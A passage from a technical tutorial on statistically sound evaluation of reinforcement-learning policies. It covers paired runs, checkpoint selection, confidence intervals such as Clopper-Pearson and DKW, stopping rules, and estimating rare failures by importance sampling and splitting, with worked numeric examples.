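(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

Independent runs have ρ = 0. When the standard deviations are similar, pairing is worth about 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs, as Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, calculates. Suppose policies A and B each play 1,000 games with shared random numbers:

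| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 805 | 45 |
| A loses | 15 | 135 |

A wins 85% of its games and B 82%. If these were independent games, the approximate 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to 6.3 points, so it would be unclear which policy wins more often. The paired interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points. The correlation between paired outcomes is 0.79, so the 1,000 pairs estimate the difference about as precisely as 4,700 independent runs per policy.

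Hoeffding's inequality cannot use this correlation. Its error limit must hold for any paired differences between −1 and 1, so at n = 100 the limit rises from 0.192 for independent runs to 0.272 for paired ones. To benefit from pairing, the engineer needs a method that uses the observed pairs. For wins and losses, one exact method uses only the 60 games in which the results differ. If the policies were equally good, each of these games would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur about once in 7,400 experiments.

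Pairing can also make a comparison less precise. Suppose a gust blows a robot left or right with equal probability, and one policy steers the robot past a hole on its left while the other steers it past a hole on its right. With a shared gust, the robot always falls in under exactly one of the policies, so the outcomes have a correlation of −1 and the variance of their difference is twice what it would be with independent gusts. *Luck Is Not Skill* also gives a counterexample to the claim that pairing always reduces variance.

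Shared random numbers can lose their effect if the simulator draws them all from a single stream. Once one policy causes an extra random event, every later number in the stream is used for a different event in each run. Tying each number to an event, such as "ghost 2, step 57", prevents this because both runs then use the same number for the same event.

Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy with and without a basic income. With 44 runs in total, the paired 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality excluded zero, while the independent interval did not. However, Sharma's random seeds controlled both the training and the evaluation of the policies, so these correlations may not apply to two policies that are already trained.

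On physical robots, researchers can repeat a scene's initial layout but not every random disturbance. Runs are also scarce: *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials per setting as typical. With 50 trials per policy, Hoeffding's inequality can establish a difference only if it exceeds 27 percentage points, so a more efficient test is worth using.

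Snyder and colleagues warn that a test designed for a fixed number of trials becomes invalid if researchers run 50 trials, find no clear winner and add 50 more. If the policies are equally good, testing after 50 trials and again after 100, each time with a 5% false-alarm rate, raises the overall rate to about 8%. Their test, STEP, lets researchers check the results repeatedly. The researcher sets a maximum number of trials and a limit on false alarms. After each pair of trials, the two success counts determine whether to declare one policy better or continue. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a verdict. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

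### Choosing among checkpoints

Training often produces dozens of checkpoints, and engineers tend to report the best one. Suppose 40 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and an engineer runs each of them 50 times. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 83% on average, just by chance. A bound calculated for a single policy doesn't account for the engineer picking the checkpoint with the highest score.

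One correction is to make the bounds hold for all checkpoints at once. The chance that at least one of m bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so giving each bound a failure probability of δ/m keeps the total at δ. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe the same division of δ for estimating the many transition probabilities of an unknown MDP. The number of runs per checkpoint becomes

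n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For m = 40, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is 1,476 runs per checkpoint, twice the 738 needed for a single policy. The bound for the winner holds whichever checkpoint wins. The winner's true success rate is also at most 2ε, or 10 percentage points, below that of the best checkpoint, because the winner's score may be up to ε too high and the best checkpoint's up to ε too low. The sum rule works even if the checkpoints' errors are not independent, so the engineer can use the same random numbers for all of them.

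The number m must include every policy that could have been selected, not just those in the final report. The same applies to the training loop of Chakraborty and colleagues, who evaluate the network after each round to decide whether to continue. If a loop has at most five rounds and stops at the first good score, a 95% guarantee with ε = 0.05 takes 1,060 runs per round instead of 738.

An engineer can use fewer runs by choosing the winner from a small number of runs and then evaluating it again with new ones. Running 40 checkpoints 50 times each takes 2,000 runs, and estimating the winner's success rate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes another 738. The total is 2,738 runs, compared with 59,040 for bounding all 40 checkpoints. The new runs need no correction, provided the engineer leaves the winner's first 50 runs out of the reported average. They give a valid estimate of how well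 the winner performs, but they do not show that it is the best of the 40.

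## When a stated confidence level can be trusted

When an engineer reports a success rate "with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the method that produced the interval. Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality always reach the requested confidence level, but they are wide. Many tools use formulas that give narrower intervals, but some of these formulas produce intervals that miss the true value more often than the stated level allows.

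### Coverage that holds only on average

A method's coverage is the probability that its interval will contain the true value, and it depends on that value. For a success or crash rate, one can compute coverage exactly because n runs have only n + 1 possible counts. The coverage at a true rate p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. A method is sound if its coverage is at least the stated level for every possible p.

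Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that several popular methods reach the stated confidence level only on average, assuming that all success rates between 0% and 100% are equally likely. For example, a method with 97% coverage for success rates between 5% and 95%, and 77% coverage outside that range, has an average coverage of 95%. But training pushes a policy's success rate towards 100%, so the method is least reliable for the policies that engineers most want to deploy.

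### When no run crashes

The textbook interval for a rate is the Wald interval. If a share p̂ of n runs crashed, it is

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula treats p̂ as if it followed a bell curve and uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true one.

Suppose a policy crashes in 1% of runs and an engineer simulates 100 runs. There is a 37% chance that none of them crash. In that case the estimated crash rate p̂ is 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate of 1%, whatever confidence level the engineer chose. Across all possible crash counts, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

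The Wilson interval avoids the zero width. It contains every rate p within z · √(p(1 − p)/n) of p̂, where the square root is the standard deviation p̂ would have if p were the true rate. But the interval is still unsound. When the true crash rate is 0.17%, the 95% Wilson interval from 100 runs contains it only 84% of the time, because a single crash puts the lower limit at 0.18%. The Agresti-Coull, arcsine, logit and Student's t intervals are also unsound.

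Even specialists have misjudged one of these methods. Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which widens it slightly, as sound. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, later wrote that it is not sound and that it fails at confidence levels of about 95% and above. With 100 runs and a true crash rate of 0.03%, the 99% interval contains the true rate only 97% of the time.

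### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's method asks which crash rates are compatible with the observed count. If k of n runs crashed, the lower limit ℓ and the upper limit u solve

- P(k or more crashes, if the rate is ℓ) = δ/2
- P(k or fewer crashes, if the rate is u) = δ/2.

If no run crashed, ℓ is 0, and if every run crashed, u is 1. The probabilities are binomial sums, so the second equation is Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · uⁱ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2. Statistical libraries solve both equations.

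Soundness follows from bounding the chance of error at each limit. The upper limit falls below the true rate p only when the count is so low that, at rate p, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ/2. The chance of getting such a count is therefore at most δ/2. By the same argument, the lower limit exceeds p with probability at most δ/2, so the interval misses p with probability at most δ.

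For 100 runs and 95% confidence, the intervals for the crash rate are:

| Crashes | Wald | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.036 | 0 to 0.136 |
| 17 | 0.096 to 0.244 | 0.102 to 0.258 | 0.034 to 0.306 |

With 17 crashes, the Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly wider than the Wald interval and little more than half as wide as Hoeffding's. Its coverage often exceeds the stated level, but by much less than the coverage of Hoeffding's bound does. Budde and colleagues computed coverage for 50 runs at 90% confidence and found that the coverage of Hoeffding's bound was above 98% for every true rate.

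### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Recomputing the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough can save runs, but the confidence level is then no longer guaranteed, even for intervals that are sound when the number of runs is fixed in advance. With the Wald interval, this procedure stops after the first run, because the width is then zero.

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a crash rate to within 5 percentage points at 90% confidence, and stops testing as soon as the Clopper-Pearson interval is at most 10 points wide. If no run crashes, testing stops after 29 runs, with an interval from 0 to 9.8%. If one of the first 29 runs crashes and no other does, it stops after 45 runs, with an interval from 0.1% to 10.1%. If the true crash rate is 10.2%, which is above both intervals, these outcomes have probabilities of 4.4% and 2.6%, so the upper limit is too low at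 least 7% of the time. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be too low at most 5% of the time.

The interval is narrow when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, so the rule tends to stop when the results happen to be extreme. Budde and colleagues computed the coverage of this procedure for the same precision and confidence level and found it drops below 90% for some true rates.

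In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that with standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson, some true rates will almost surely fall outside the interval at some point if checking continues forever. They found six earlier papers on MDPs with unknown transition probabilities that mistakenly use such intervals for repeated checking, which invalidates the papers' proofs of correctness.

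### Valid ways to save runs

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. The Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half the runs crash, so the engineer can compute from that case how many runs are enough whatever the result. For a precision of 5 percentage points at 90% confidence, Budde and colleagues give 290 runs.

A two-stage method can need fewer runs. The engineer makes some pilot runs, uses them only to choose the number of new runs, n, and then computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from those n runs alone. Suppose 2 of 50 pilot runs crash, the engineer plans 100 more, and 4 of those crash. The 90% interval is 1.4% to 8.9%, which is narrow enough, and the total is 150 runs. The guarantee holds because the results of the second stage did not affect how many runs it had. If 20 of the 100 runs had crashed, the interval would have been wider than planned but still valid,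 and the engineer would have had to report it rather than try another batch.

To allow several attempts, the engineer can divide δ among them. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) describes a stopping rule that checks Clopper-Pearson intervals at a planned series of stages, each with an adjustable confidence level. With s stages, an error probability of δ/s per stage keeps the total at or below δ, by the same sum rule as for choosing among checkpoints.

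The number of stages can be unlimited. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) sets the total number of runs at stage i to n · i² and the error probability of that stage to δ/2ⁱ, so that the probabilities for all stages, starting from i = 1, add up to δ. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the fifth stage has 2,500 runs and an error of 0.038 for returns between 0 and 1, compared with 0.027 if the engineer had planned exactly 2,500 runs.

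Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which give a range for the crash rate after every run. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these ranges contain the true rate. In one version, the program keeps a score for each candidate crash rate q, starting at 1. Before each run, it estimates the probability of a crash from the earlier runs. After the run, it multiplies the score by the probability it had assigned to the observed outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome under q. If q is the true rate, the expected score stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The program can therefore discard q when its score reaches 1/δ.

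Suppose the program predicts a crash with probability (crashes so far + 1)/(runs so far + 2). After 100 runs without a crash, the crash rates not ruled out at 95% confidence are those below 7.3%, compared with 3.6% for Clopper-Pearson. In return for the looser bound, the engineer can use the results so far to decide when to stop. On MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, the tool that Kueffner and colleagues built needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, partly because of other improvements.

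### Why expected rewards need limits

A crash rate always lies between 0 and 1, but a return may have no such limits, and then no method can give a useful two-sided guarantee for it.

A game that pays 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 1. There is a 61% chance that 500 runs all return 0, and the usual normal interval, the mean plus or minus z standard errors, is then 0 to 0. Budde and colleagues tested this case and measured a coverage of about 39% for a nominal 95% interval. If the rare payment were a million, the expected reward would be 1,000, but those 500 zeros would look the same. No finite upper limit can therefore be correct for every possible payment. For a policy that causes a rare but enormous loss, the same problem affects the lower limit, which matters more for safety.

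As in the Pac-Man example, a step limit and limits on the reward per step solve the problem by bounding the return. Discounting also bounds it. With a discount factor γ below 1 and rewards between 0 and rₘₐₓ, the return is at most rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) for a run of any length, or 100 when γ = 0.99 and rₘₐₓ = 1. The simulation can also stop after h steps, because later rewards add at most γʰ · rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). With these values and h = 1,000, that is about 0.004.

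### A band around the whole distribution

Hoeffding's inequality applies once the returns have known limits a and b, but it uses only their average and ignores their spread. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which they say no one had used in statistical model checking before.

Let F(x) be the probability that a run's return is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of the n simulated runs whose return is at most x. The inequality states that

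P(the largest gap between F̂(x) and F(x), over all x, exceeds Δ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nΔ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true curve F lies within Δ of F̂ everywhere. This also gives bounds on quantiles and on the average of the worst runs.

The expected reward depends on F through the identity J = b − ∫ₐᵇ F(x) dx. A higher curve means more low returns, so the highest curve in the band gives the lower limit for J and the lowest curve gives the upper limit:

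b − ∫ₐᵇ min(1, F̂(x) + Δ) dx ≤ J ≤ b − ∫ₐᵇ max(0, F̂(x) − Δ) dx.

The program can compute both limits without integrating. For the lower limit, it replaces the highest fraction Δ of the returns with a, then averages all the returns. For the upper limit, it replaces the lowest fraction Δ with b and averages in the same way.

Suppose returns can range from 0 to 100, and out of 100 runs, 10 return 20, 80 return 30 and 10 return 40. The average is 30. At 95% confidence Δ is 0.136, which corresponds to 13.6 runs. Replacing the highest 13.6 returns (the ten 40s and 3.6 of the 30s) with 0 lowers the average by 5.1, giving a lower limit of 24.9. Replacing the lowest 13.6 with 100 raises the average by 10.5, giving an upper limit of 40.5. Hoeffding's interval is wider, at 30 ± 13.6.

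The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V instead. A common two-sided version has the error

√(2V · ln(4/δ)/n) + 7(b − a) · ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Here V is about 20, so the first term is only 1.3, but the second is 10.3. The second term shrinks much faster as n grows. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the order of the methods changes:

| Method | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
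| Hoeffding | 16.4 to 43.6 | 28.6 to 31.4 |
| DKW | 24.9 to 40.5 | 29.5 to 31.1 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 18.3 to 41.7 | 29.8 to 30.2 |
| Normal (unsound) | 29.1 to 30.9 | 29.9 to 30.1 |

Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and is at least half as wide. The two intervals are the same when every return is either a or b, as with wins and losses. DKW also has no advantage when the engineer must choose n in advance for a given ε, because in the worst case its interval is as wide as Hoeffding's. Recomputing the DKW interval until it is narrow enough is unsound, as it is for Clopper-Pearson.

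### Runs that can last indefinitely

Some tasks have no natural step limit. If a robot repeats a grasp until it succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, the expected number of attempts is 2, but any number is possible. The same happens whenever a run can repeat a loop that earns a reward.

In theory, the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward still limit how much very long runs can add to the expected reward. Budde and colleagues derive such a bound but say it has no practical use. For a model with five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, keeping the omitted part of the expected reward below 1 would take more than 500 million steps per run.

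If rewards are never negative, however, the lower DKW limit remains valid, since it replaces the highest returns with 0 and never uses b. Budde and colleagues show that it approaches the true value as runs accumulate. One of their models counts how many draws of four coupons it takes to collect all 15 kinds, which is 12.82 on average. With 100 runs, the 95% interval reported in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* starts at 10.08 and has no upper end. With 1,000 runs, it starts at 11.82. A lower limit is useful if the number is a reward. If the number is time or fuel used, the engineer learns that the policy needs at least 11.82 on average, but usually has to know how much it could need at most.

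An engineer who needs both limits can include the step limit in the claim, for example by reporting the expected cost over the first 1,000 steps and the share of runs unfinished by then.

### What the tools do

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 SMC tools. When the user fixes the number of runs for estimating a probability, five of the eight tools that support this use a sound method. Three use Hoeffding's bound, and two, Cosmos and Uppaal SMC, use Clopper-Pearson. When the user asks for a given precision, only two of ten tools use a sound method, which is Hoeffding's bound in both. Most of the others stop sampling once the confidence interval is narrow enough. PRISM uses Student's t intervals whether the user fixes the number of runs or the precision.

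For expected rewards, only Cosmos and Plasma Lab use a sound method, and only when the return has an obvious upper limit. Otherwise, Cosmos reports an interval based on a normal approximation, and Plasma Lab reports an estimate without error bounds. The survey covers defaults as of 2024, and a tool may offer a sound method as an option. Budde and colleagues added Clopper-Pearson and DKW to their own tool, modes, which now defaults to sound methods.

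To see whether unsound methods cause errors on realistic models, they estimated expected rewards in 44 benchmark cases, mostly network protocols. For each case, they repeated the whole analysis 5,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value. The methods in the first four rows used 1,000 runs per analysis. Chow-Robbins, which stops when the normal interval is narrow enough, had a target error of 10% of the estimate.

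| Method | Cases with coverage significantly below 95% | Lowest coverage | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 of 44 | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| Student's t | 9 of 44 | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| Hoeffding | 0 of 44 | 100% | 100% |
| DKW | 0 of 44 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Chow-Robbins | 16 of 44 | 72.3% | 93.7% |

Sound methods took much longer. When Budde and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to reach the same 10% precision, 39 of the 44 cases exceeded a ten-minute limit. With 500,000 runs, DKW intervals were on average 1.72 times narrower than Hoeffding's, close to the maximum of 2.

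### Are approximate intervals good enough?

The same experiments are a good reason to use the normal interval. Its average coverage was 94.6%, and even in the worst case it missed the true value 9% of the time instead of 5%. In the coupon model with a limit of 850 steps, 1,000 runs gave a normal interval of about ±0.28. Hoeffding's interval was ±36.5, which is almost useless when the true value is 12.82. The DKW interval ran from about 12 to 49, because its upper limit has to allow for a few runs that last all 850 steps. An engineer who wants to know whether a change to the training program helped will learn more from the normal interval.

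This argument is weak for success and crash rates. Clopper-Pearson needs only slightly more runs than the Wald interval, so there is no good reason to accept a method that can give a crash rate of exactly zero.

For rewards, the decision depends on whether rare runs could dominate the average, which cannot be determined from the simulated returns. In the game with the rare payment, the normal interval is narrowest when the sample contains no payment. Average coverage of 94.6% on the benchmarks is weak evidence that the interval is reliable for a policy that might lose a great deal once in 1,000 runs, because coverage fell to 39% in that situation. The step limit or the largest possible loss has to come from knowledge of the task.

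Stopping rules are harder to justify. The Chow-Robbins rule was wrong in up to 28% of analyses, more than five times the stated error rate. A two-stage method would avoid this with modestly more runs.

When a sound interval for the expected reward is too wide to be useful, an engineer can report the normal interval, labelled as approximate, and add a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of runs whose return falls below a minimum acceptable level. This bound doesn't require the return to have limits, because it depends only on whether each run's return is below that level.

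## Finding and bounding rare failures

Like the crash at the rare junction, a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 simulated runs. It also hardly changes the average return. If each failure reduces a run's reward by 500 points, the expected reward falls by only 0.5. With the Pac-Man rewards, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 12.5 million runs to estimate the mean that precisely.

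In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 runs. An engineer would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, more runs than its training took.

### Runs without a failure

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit u is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

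(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded up. The bound is the Clopper-Pearson limit with all of δ assigned to the upper side. After 100 clean runs it is 3.0%, compared with 3.6% for the two-sided interval in the previous section. For trials on real robots, *Physical AI* gives 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, and warns that trials with the same set-up or operator may not be independent.

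Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a failure. Suppose an engineer accepts a policy only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is below the highest tolerable rate, and that this limit is wrong with probability at most δ. A policy that exceeds the tolerable rate can pass only if the limit is wrong, so it passes with probability at most δ. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves this for any valid upper bound on a performance measure.

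A good policy can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 runs. Adding runs after seeing a failure would invalidate the guarantee, as in the previous section. To allow for one failure, the engineer has to plan about 47,400 runs from the start.

The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits to decide whether to accept outside vendors' policies that the buyer can run but not inspect. It counts a run as a failure if the run breaks the safety limit or doesn't achieve the goal, because a policy could avoid every safety violation by ending each run immediately. At 90% confidence, 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5%.

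### Absolute and relative error

Hoeffding's inequality needs about 184 million runs to estimate a failure rate to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence, over 6,000 times as many as the zero-failure bound needs. It needs this many because its guarantee covers every failure rate p. The variance of a single run's result, p(1 − p), is highest at p = 50%, where it is 2,500 times larger than at 1 in 10,000. The zero-failure bound gives only an upper limit, and it applies only if no run fails.

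Both calculations use an absolute error, a fixed distance from the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in a million, an estimate that is off by 0.0001 may be 100 times too high. Budde and colleagues note that for rare events one may prefer a relative error, which is a percentage of the true rate. For small p, the number of runs needed for a relative error r at 95% confidence is roughly

n ≈ 1.96²/(r² · p).

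Estimating a small failure probability p to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384/p independent simulation runs. The engineer therefore has to see about 384 failures, however rare they are. If the policy fails once in a million runs, that takes about 384 million runs.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a less extreme case. A policy for the four-legged Go2 robot failed in about 0.036% of runs, or once in 2,800. Collecting 100 failures, enough for a relative error of about 20%, would take 280,000 runs.

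Some applications need much lower rates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled a self-driving car over 9,100 hours of operation. With the policy's failure rate set to 10⁻⁵, the probability of an accident exceeded 3% in the worst case. With 10⁻⁶ it was well below 1%, but according to the paper, demonstrating such a low rate may be very challenging. If the rate were per run, demonstrating it would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

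*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that the rarity of an event does not hinder exact model checking, although a large number of states does.

### Quantiles and the average of the worst runs

An engineer who can define failure in advance, for example as a collision or a return below −100, can estimate its probability directly. Two other measures describe the bad runs without a definition of failure. The t-quantile is the smallest value v for which at least a share t of runs have a return of v or less. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return of the worst share t of runs.

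Suppose policy A returns 90 or 110 with equal probability, while policy B returns 110 in 98% of runs and −390 in the other 2%. Both have an expected reward of 100. The 5% quantile is 90 for A and 110 for B, so it makes B look better. It only marks the edge of the worst 5% and doesn't depend on how bad the runs beyond that edge are. The CVaR at 5% is 90 for A. For B it is

(0.02 · (−390) + 0.03 · 110)/0.05 = −90.

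Budde and colleagues define CVaR as the average over the lowest fraction of outcomes. These are the worst outcomes when measuring a reward. For a cost such as fuel or time, the highest outcomes are the worst, so the engineer has to reverse the sign before calculating CVaR.

The DKW inequality from the previous section bounds both measures, since it puts the true distribution within Δ of the simulated one. The t-quantile then lies between the simulated quantiles at t − Δ and t + Δ. For the lower limit on CVaR, the program replaces the highest fraction Δ of returns with the lowest possible return, then averages the lowest fraction t. For the upper limit, it drops the lowest fraction Δ and averages the next fraction t. All these limits hold simultaneously, at the same confidence level as the limits on the mean.

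CVaR has an advantage over the mean here, because very high returns don't affect it. In the coupon model, where the interval for the mean had no upper bound, Budde and colleagues estimated the CVaR at 30% from 100 runs as 8.90, with a 95% interval from 4.56 to 10.14. With 1,000 runs, the estimate was 8.71, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21. The interval for the 30% quantile also narrowed, from 9–11 to 10–11. In a model of an embedded control system, their tool could bound the quantile but not the mean or the CVaR, because it found no lower limit for the rewards.

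These experiments do not test the method on rare failures. They use t = 30%, and the outcomes are numbers of draws and amounts of time, so the lowest 30% may well be the best runs. A smaller t requires many more runs, because the data give a lower limit only if t is larger than Δ. At 95% confidence, this takes more than 738 runs for t = 5% and more than 1.8 million for t = 0.1%.

Even well above this minimum, the interval can be wide. If 200 of 10,000 runs of policy B return −390, and the lowest possible return is −500, the interval for the CVaR at 5% is about −256 to 46. For the same runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a return below −100 is about 1.7% to 2.3%, so defining the failure in advance gives a much more precise result.

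### Importance sampling

In ordinary simulation, nearly all runs cover situations that the policy handles well. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose a policy drives on random tracks. One track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend, where the policy crashes with probability 0.1, and the policy never crashes elsewhere. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineer changes the simulator so that half the tracks have a hairpin:

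| Track | Real probability p(x) | Probability in the test q(x) | Weight p(x)/q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Other | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

In 1,000 runs, the policy meets about 500 hairpins and crashes about 50 times. Each crash counts as 0.002 instead of 1, so the estimated crash probability per run is 50 · 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001. Its relative standard error is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 runs for the same precision.

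The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. If f(x) is the probability of a crash on track x, the mean of the weighted result is

Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σₓ p(x) · f(x),

which is the true crash rate. The proposal q can be any distribution that gives a positive probability to every track on which the policy might crash.

This condition matters if the engineer has overlooked a danger. Suppose one track in 1,000 also has a narrow bridge, where the policy crashes half the time. The true crash rate is then 6 in 10,000. If the test never includes a bridge, the estimate stays around 1 in 10,000 however many runs the engineer makes.

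Including very few bridges is little better in practice. If the test contains one bridge in 100,000 tracks, each crash there has a weight of 100. The estimate is again unbiased, so it is correct on average over many evaluations. But 99.5% of 1,000-run evaluations contain no such crash and give about 1 in 10,000, which is six times too low, and the narrow spread of their results doesn't reveal the error. A single bridge crash would raise the estimate to about 0.1. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that importance sampling can fail when the proposal does not cover the target distribution well.

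One precaution is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the real distribution. If that share is 10%, no track has a weight above 10. The Go2 evaluation also uses a mixture, to give every scenario a positive probability. However, when the proposal changes the random events at every step, the weight of a run is the product of its step weights. Over 100 steps with weights between 0.8 and 1.2, the product can be as small as 2 · 10⁻¹⁰ or as large as 80 million.

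Such weights also make it hard to give a valid confidence interval. In *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) consider this the main limitation of importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposed an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples.

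Uesato and colleagues show that if the engineer controls only the start of a run and the outcome is still random, the proposal q(x) that gives the lowest variance is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). In the example, this would put a hairpin in 31% of tests and a bridge in 69%. With 1,000 runs, the relative standard error would be 4.4%. Ordinary simulation would need about 870,000 runs to match that.

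The engineer doesn't know f, and a policy that rarely fails provides almost no data to learn it from. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures using results from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which failed more often. They used the predictions to choose start conditions, then weighted the results. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate at 95% confidence, this method needed 750 runs for a simulated racing car, compared with 11,000 for ordinary simulation. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. They checked the estimates against 5 million ordinary runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

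The method assumes that the final policy fails in similar situations to its predecessors. If it has a new weakness, the predictor may underestimate the probability of failure in those situations. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary simulation in parallel, which at most doubles the number of runs, and using its estimate if it finds several failures.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to language models, where the rare event comes from the model's random choice of words. They change the model's parameters to make the event more frequent and use the changed model as the proposal distribution. The importance weights multiply across the words of a text, which can make estimates unstable for long texts, so their training objective balances making the event common against keeping the estimate stable. They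 tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities as they are and makes copies of the runs that get closest to failure. Suppose a car following a truck crashes in one run in a million. The engineer defines six levels, for example a gap below 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 metres, and finally contact. If a car at one level has a 10% chance of reaching the next, the procedure works as follows:

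1. Start 1,000 runs and stop each one when the gap falls below 20 metres or the run ends. About 100 runs reach this level.
2. Save the complete state of each of those runs.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from states chosen at random among the saved ones, with fresh random numbers, and stop each when it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat this up to the last level, then multiply the six shares of runs that reached their level.

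The expected result is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Jegourel and colleagues give a formula for the precision. With n runs per level and a probability γᵢ of passing level i, the relative variance is at least

(1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − γᵢ)/γᵢ.

The relative variance here is at least 6 · 9/1,000, which gives a relative standard error of at least 23%. The procedure uses 6,000 partial runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million full runs to reach a 23% error. The method works best with many levels, each equally hard to reach from the one before.

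This version, which uses a set number of runs per level, is called Fixed Effort. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes an alternative, RESTART, which follows one run, splits it whenever it rises to a new level, and stops copies that move away from failure.

Choosing the levels is difficult because if no run reaches one of them, the procedure gives no usable estimate. An adaptive version sets the levels as it goes. It completes a batch of runs, discards those that came least close to failure, and replaces them with copies of the others. But it has to store whole runs, so Jegourel and colleagues suggest using it first to find good levels, then using the simpler version for the final estimate.

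The score that defines the levels matters even more. Ideally, a state has a higher score exactly when failure is more likely from there. If most crashes come from cars cutting in from the side, the gap to the truck is a poor score, and few of the copied runs will lead to a crash. Splitting also doesn't help if the failure happens in a single step without warning. Earlier automatic scores were ineffective for failures that depend on unlikely timing, so *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) includes timer values in the score.

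*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving cars, discusses subset simulation, which approaches a rare failure through a series of increasingly dangerous traffic scenarios. Industry practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables were a major limitation.

### Searching for failures

An engineer who wants to repair a policy needs examples of its failures and may not care how likely each one is. Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor to find such examples. For each test of the racing car, the program drew 1,000 random tracks and ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk. For the median policy, this method found a crash after 5 runs, while random testing needed 1,000. For the humanoid, the program chose among 10,000 starting poses and needed 33 runs instead of 110,000.

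Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second policy to cause failures. This adversary controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define its reward in three parts:

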